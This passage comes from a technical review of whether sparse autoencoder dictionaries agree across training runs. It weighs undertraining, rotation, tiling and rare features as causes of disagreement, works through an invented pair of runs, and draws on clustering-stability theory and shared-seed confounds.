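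ConSDL also divides concepts more finely than other designs. On CLIP, a ReLU latent for beer bottles had five ConSDL counterparts, including separate ones for bottle necks and bubbles. When the dictionary was made four times as wide and the number of active latents rose with it, a ReLU latent for golden retrievers hardly changed (a cosine of 0.99), while ConSDL's original latent corresponded to six narrower ones. Two repeatable methods can produce different levels of detail, and agreement between seeds can't show which level the model uses.

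### Training on more data

Perhaps SAEs simply need more data. When Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with their 500-million-token reference, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-latent classifiers were already close to the reference after 5 million tokens. Several other scores went up and down without a clear trend, but the matching of individual latents kept improving. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

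| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A strict match meets Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent, and a "same partner" match meets the same definition without the cosine threshold. At 5 million tokens, most latents already had an identifiable partner, but few pointed in nearly the same direction. An SAE can therefore score well on standard benchmarks long before its latents have settled.

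The runs probably weren't independent. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be extremely unlikely with different random starts. If the SAEs did share their starting weights, the table mostly measures how close a short run has come to the result of a longer one. Two runs with different seeds might agree less.

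It is also unclear whether data or training time made the difference. The paper says that the number of optimisation steps was the same for every amount of data, but also that training used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true.

Too little training, in either sense, can therefore cause poor matching, and a good reconstruction score doesn't rule it out. But it can't explain why Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, still found disagreement after billions of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different fractions of the data converge on the same dictionary as the data grow, but they have to assume that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features.

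## How can a flawed method be told from an underdetermined target?

When two runs disagree, training may have missed something that the data determine, or the data and the objective may allow several answers. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar measurements, partly because they want different things from a dictionary.

### Four readings of the same disagreement

Song and colleagues set the strictest standard for SAEs. They treat consistency as a precondition for using SAEs in science, because nobody can replicate a finding about latents that don't reappear under another seed, and researchers have to redo every explanation after retraining. The paper also considers SAEs trained on private data. Outsiders see only the dictionary and its explanations, so a latent's recurrence across runs is some of the best evidence they have. Song and colleagues accept a single run for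 exploration, but they want a stated and tested level of stability behind any claim about causes or safety. They think this is realistic because their TopK runs reached a mean matched cosine of 0.80.

Paulo and Belrose started from the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model and so help to check, for example, that it will never lie. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an inventory of what the model uses. On their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the activation space into categories, which they can then divide further. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to the many local optima of a nonconvex loss. This does not establish their conclusion, because such a loss can still have a single best solution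 that training fails to find.

Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. Mechanistic interpretability assumes that the model has a true mechanism, so if two SAEs produce different candidates for it, they can't both be correct.

Bhalla and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a concept lies on a curve or surface, different runs may produce "different but equally valid decompositions". They trace two other complaints about SAEs to this geometry. Steering a model along one latent can push its activations off the curve, and a latent that covers only part of the curve is hard to label by itself. They would interpret the whole curve or surface instead of individual latents.

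### What has to stay the same between runs?

Nelson et al. and Bhalla et al. contradict each other only if both are making claims about a list of directions. Suppose two runs each have two latents for hue, and the two pairs span the same plane but point in different directions. Both runs are right if the claim is only that the model represents hue in this plane, but at most one is right if the claim is that the model represents hue along those particular directions.

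*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on how representations compare across models, predicts that the starting weights and the sparsity penalty will decide whether runs agree on single directions inside a recurring subspace, but will matter less for whether they agree on the subspace. Song and colleagues allow for this too, since they list agreement between subspaces and between functions among the broader notions of agreement that still need definitions and scores.

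The argument that both runs can't be right does have force for a single feature. If two latents have a cosine of $c$, no direction can have a cosine above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with both of them. For $c=0.7$ the limit is 0.92, and for $c=0.1$ it is 0.74. A badly matched pair therefore can't consist of two accurate copies of one feature. It can consist of accurate copies of two different features, which one-to-one matching paired because nothing better was left. In that case each dictionary is incomplete, but neither is wrong.

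A coarser target is risky because any two runs will agree if the description is vague enough. For example, two SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly produce the same output, whatever latents they use. Overlap between subspaces is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds what chance and the shape of the activations would produce.

Two dictionaries with the same SAE loss can also differ in how well they match the model's computation, because the usual training objective ignores what later layers do with an activation. Suppose two features always occur together, and a neuron in a later layer responds to only one of them. Moving the activation along the other feature's direction leaves that neuron unchanged, but moving it along either direction of a rotated pair would change it. This is a reason to prefer the original pair, even though the SAE's loss is the same for both. In this case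 the data and the objective leave the answer open, and the objective is also inadequate. If no later computation treats the two features differently, the plane spanned by their directions may be all there is to find.

### What each cause predicts

The table lists what each cause would produce if it acted alone, based on the mechanisms and toy cases in earlier sections. Real dictionaries probably mix several causes.

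| Cause | Loss across runs | Matched cosines | Subspace overlap above chance | Replacement by a group from the other run | Agreement after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Still falling; may differ | Many just below the threshold | Moderate | Partly works | Rises |
| Too few latents, or $k$ too small | Nearly tied | Middling, or high if all runs learn the same blend | Moderate | Partly works | Changes little |
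| Too many latents, or $k$ too large | Nearly tied | High for some latents, low for spare ones | High | Often works | Changes little |
| Weak encoder | Similar, but better codes lower it | Can be high while codes differ | Can be high | May need recomputed codes | Changes little |
| Free rotation | Tied | Often low within small groups | Near 1 for the right groups | Works for whole groups | No change |
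| Tiling | Tied | High on a curve, near misses in more dimensions | Near 1 for the right groups | Works for whole groups | No change |
| Different granularity | Nearly tied | One good match, the rest poor | Partial | Works for clean splits, not for merged latents | Uncertain |
| Rare features | Nearly tied | Near zero | None | Fails | Changes little |
| Noise | Nearly tied | Near zero | None beyond the effect of covariance | Fails | Changes little |

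In studies that report the loss for each seed, the losses are similar. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's five SAEs left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, although only 12% of matched latents had interchangeable effects. The five small SAEs that Suvorikova and colleagues trained on a story model left between 14.3% and 14.7% unexplained. No run in either set was an obvious failure compared with the others.

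Runs with similar losses could all have stopped equally far from the best solution. Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK SAEs, for instance, had errors far above zero on their synthetic data, where zero error was possible. So besides comparing losses, one has to try to lower them, by training longer or by searching for better codes with the dictionary held fixed.

Even a fairly low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's control SAEs with random decoder directions still explained 81.5% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for ordinary SAEs. The control SAEs did this by using about twice as many active latents.

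Training for longer should distinguish undertraining from most of the other causes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the unstable share had levelled off by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising, though more slowly. Undertraining therefore probably doesn't explain the latents that almost never recur, but it may explain some of those that recur in only some runs.

Comparing the latents' meanings helps interpret the matched cosines. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10, using 20 pairs from each range of cosines. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Of the 16,383 pairs, 1,423 were in the middle range and 1,320 had cosines below 0.34. Latents in the middle range seem to share some meaning, as they would if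 runs had rotated or divided the same concepts. The pairs with the lowest cosines look unrelated, which fits rare features or noise better than rotated or divided concepts.

Some rows of the table are hard to tell apart. Confusing free rotation with tiling does little harm, because in both cases a researcher should study the group instead of its individual members. Confusing a rare feature with noise is more serious, because the researcher could discard a real feature or keep a spurious one. These two rows have almost the same entries in every column, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the table, such as whether the latent turns up again in further runs or helps another SAE reconstruct activations on new text.

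### Diagnosing an invented pair of runs

Suppose two runs each learn ten latents in a 768-dimensional space. One-to-one matching pairs them as follows:

| Run A | Run B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Four common features | The same four features | 0.95 each |
| Three features that always occur together | Three rotated directions | 0.67 each |
| Animals | Pets | 1.00 |
| Words starting with "wr" | Farm animals | 0.05 |
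| No clear meaning | No clear meaning | 0.05 |

The mean matched cosine is 0.69, and half of the pairs reach 0.7. Run A leaves 10.00% of the variance unexplained and run B leaves 10.01%. If neither longer training nor a slower search for codes noticeably reduces the unexplained variance or brings the runs closer together, then undertraining and a weak encoder are unlikely causes of the disagreement.

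The three rotated latents are easy to account for. If A's directions are the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ of a three-dimensional subspace, B's could be

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These are also perpendicular unit vectors. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 2/3, so all six latents are orphans, yet the sets span the same subspace. Their overlap is 1, compared with about 0.004 for random three-dimensional subspaces. If the feature strengths vary independently between 1 and 2, both runs reconstruct every input exactly with positive activations. Replacing one of A's latents with its partner in B gives an error of 68%, while replacing it with the best weighted sum of B's three latents gives an error of 3%.

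The "farm animals" latent is an orphan only because "pets" is already matched to A's animal latent. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A gives "farm animals" a cosine of 1.00. If every animal in the data is either a pet or a farm animal, B's two latents together reproduce A's animal latent exactly.

No group of latents in B can replace A's latent for "wr". Suppose that this feature occurs on one token in a thousand, and that adding A's latent to B's dictionary cuts the unexplained variance on those tokens from 20% to 10%. If those tokens have typical variance, the reduction over the whole text is 0.01 percentage points, which accounts for the entire difference in loss. Run B missed a feature that run A found, and used the latent to split the animal feature in two instead.

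That leaves A's latent with no clear meaning. If adding it to B helps no more than adding a random direction, and none of 20 further runs contains it, it is probably noise. It could still be a rare feature, because a latent with a 14% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all 20 about 5% of the time.

One-to-one matching finds counterparts in B for five of A's ten latents, while these tests find equivalents for eight. The results are enough for someone who needs only the subspace spanned by the three co-occurring features, but they still don't determine the features' exact directions.

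Different loss values could have changed this diagnosis. Run B would have been a failed run if it had left 13% of the variance unexplained while seven new runs left 10% and matched run A almost perfectly. This would be true even if some of B's latents spanned the same subspace as some of A's.

### Why a good explanation is not enough

An orphan with a clear explanation looks like a real feature that the other run missed. To test how much such explanations prove, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE, then scored each explanation by whether it helped a model recognise the tokens that activated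 the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the small models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests why explanations can succeed even when the network is untrained. A random network that receives the same vector for a word each time can still pass on information about which word it received. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and the latent will be easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers only in trained models.

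The result matters for orphans because the unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to word fragments, a kind of pattern that takes little learning. Counting the tokens that activate a latent wouldn't settle the matter, since Gerasimov and colleagues found both narrow and broad latents in the stable and unstable groups.

The control doesn't show that such latents are false, because an SAE may be correctly describing the simple things a random network does, as Heap and colleagues point out. But an unstable latent needs evidence other than its explanation, such as an effect on the model's predictions.

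### Runs can agree on a wrong answer

Stability has its own limits, which clustering researchers encountered years before SAEs. Clustering divides data points into groups, and someone has to choose how many. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews a popular method, which is to choose the number of groups that gives the most stable results. Song and colleagues recommend something similar for SAEs, using agreement between runs to choose $k$.

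Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, explain why this can go wrong. They consider algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the minimum of an objective as the sample grows. They prove that if exactly one clustering minimises the objective, results from different samples converge on it, whether or not that clustering is meaningful. For example, points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but k-means (a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres) divides them into equal segments. With enough data, it gives the same segments every time, whatever number of clusters the researcher chooses.

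Another of their examples shows that a small change in the data can make disagreeing runs agree. Half of the points lie evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half lie evenly between 12 and 16. There are clearly two clusters, but the researcher asks for three, so k-means has to split one of the intervals. Splitting either one leaves a mean squared distance to the nearest center of 0.833, so different samples give different answers. If the left-hand interval instead holds 49% of the points and the right-hand one 51%, splitting the right-hand interval gives 0.823 and splitting the left-hand one gives 0.843. With enough data, every run will then split the right-hand interval, even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

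Ben-David and colleagues also separate two sources of instability, which correspond closely to an underdetermined target and a flawed method. In the first, the objective has several equally good solutions even with unlimited data. In the second, the algorithm has too little data or computing power to find the best solution, so it may return any solution within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. More data or better optimisation reduces $\varepsilon$, which helps only with the second problem.

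They proved that ties between solutions cause instability when a symmetry of the data turns one solution into another, and conjectured that other ties also cause it. Simon (2007), in *Stability of Clustering*, reports a later proof that k-means is stable exactly when the best clustering is unique.

The theory doesn't apply exactly to SAEs. It compares different samples and assumes that the algorithm approaches the optimum, whereas SAE studies usually keep the data fixed and change the starting weights. A few finite runs also can't guarantee what would happen in the limit. Ben-David (2008) notes that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed bound on the difference between the stability of finite samples and the true stability.

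But SAEs can also learn the same wrong features for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty favours absorption, so every run could learn the same "animal" latent that fails to activate on dogs. In more favourable cases, the features that the objective favours are the right ones. According to Dorrell, dictionary learning extracts sparse, independent features stably. A recurring latent is less likely to be an accident of one run, as Song and colleagues say, but it can still be an artefact of the objective shared by all the runs.

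### When the runs share a starting point

Agreement is even weaker evidence if the runs began with the same weights. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the good matches depended on the random seed those SAEs all share.

If two SAEs have the same dimensions and starting weights, each latent begins with the same direction in both, and the two directions differ only if training moves them apart. Latents that hardly move during training, including many dead ones, will therefore match between SAEs trained on different layers, whether or not those layers represent anything in common.

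The numbering of the latents offers a simple check for whether two runs shared starting weights, and this check was also available for the runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared. If the starting weights are independent, one-to-one matching pairs, on average, only one latent with a latent of the same number, however long the dictionary is. Hundreds of such pairs would suggest a shared start. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed would then show how many of the matches depended on that shared start.

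Some of the similarity between neighbouring layers is probably real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. A stable latent appears from almost any starting weights, so a shared seed is unlikely to be the only reason for its match.
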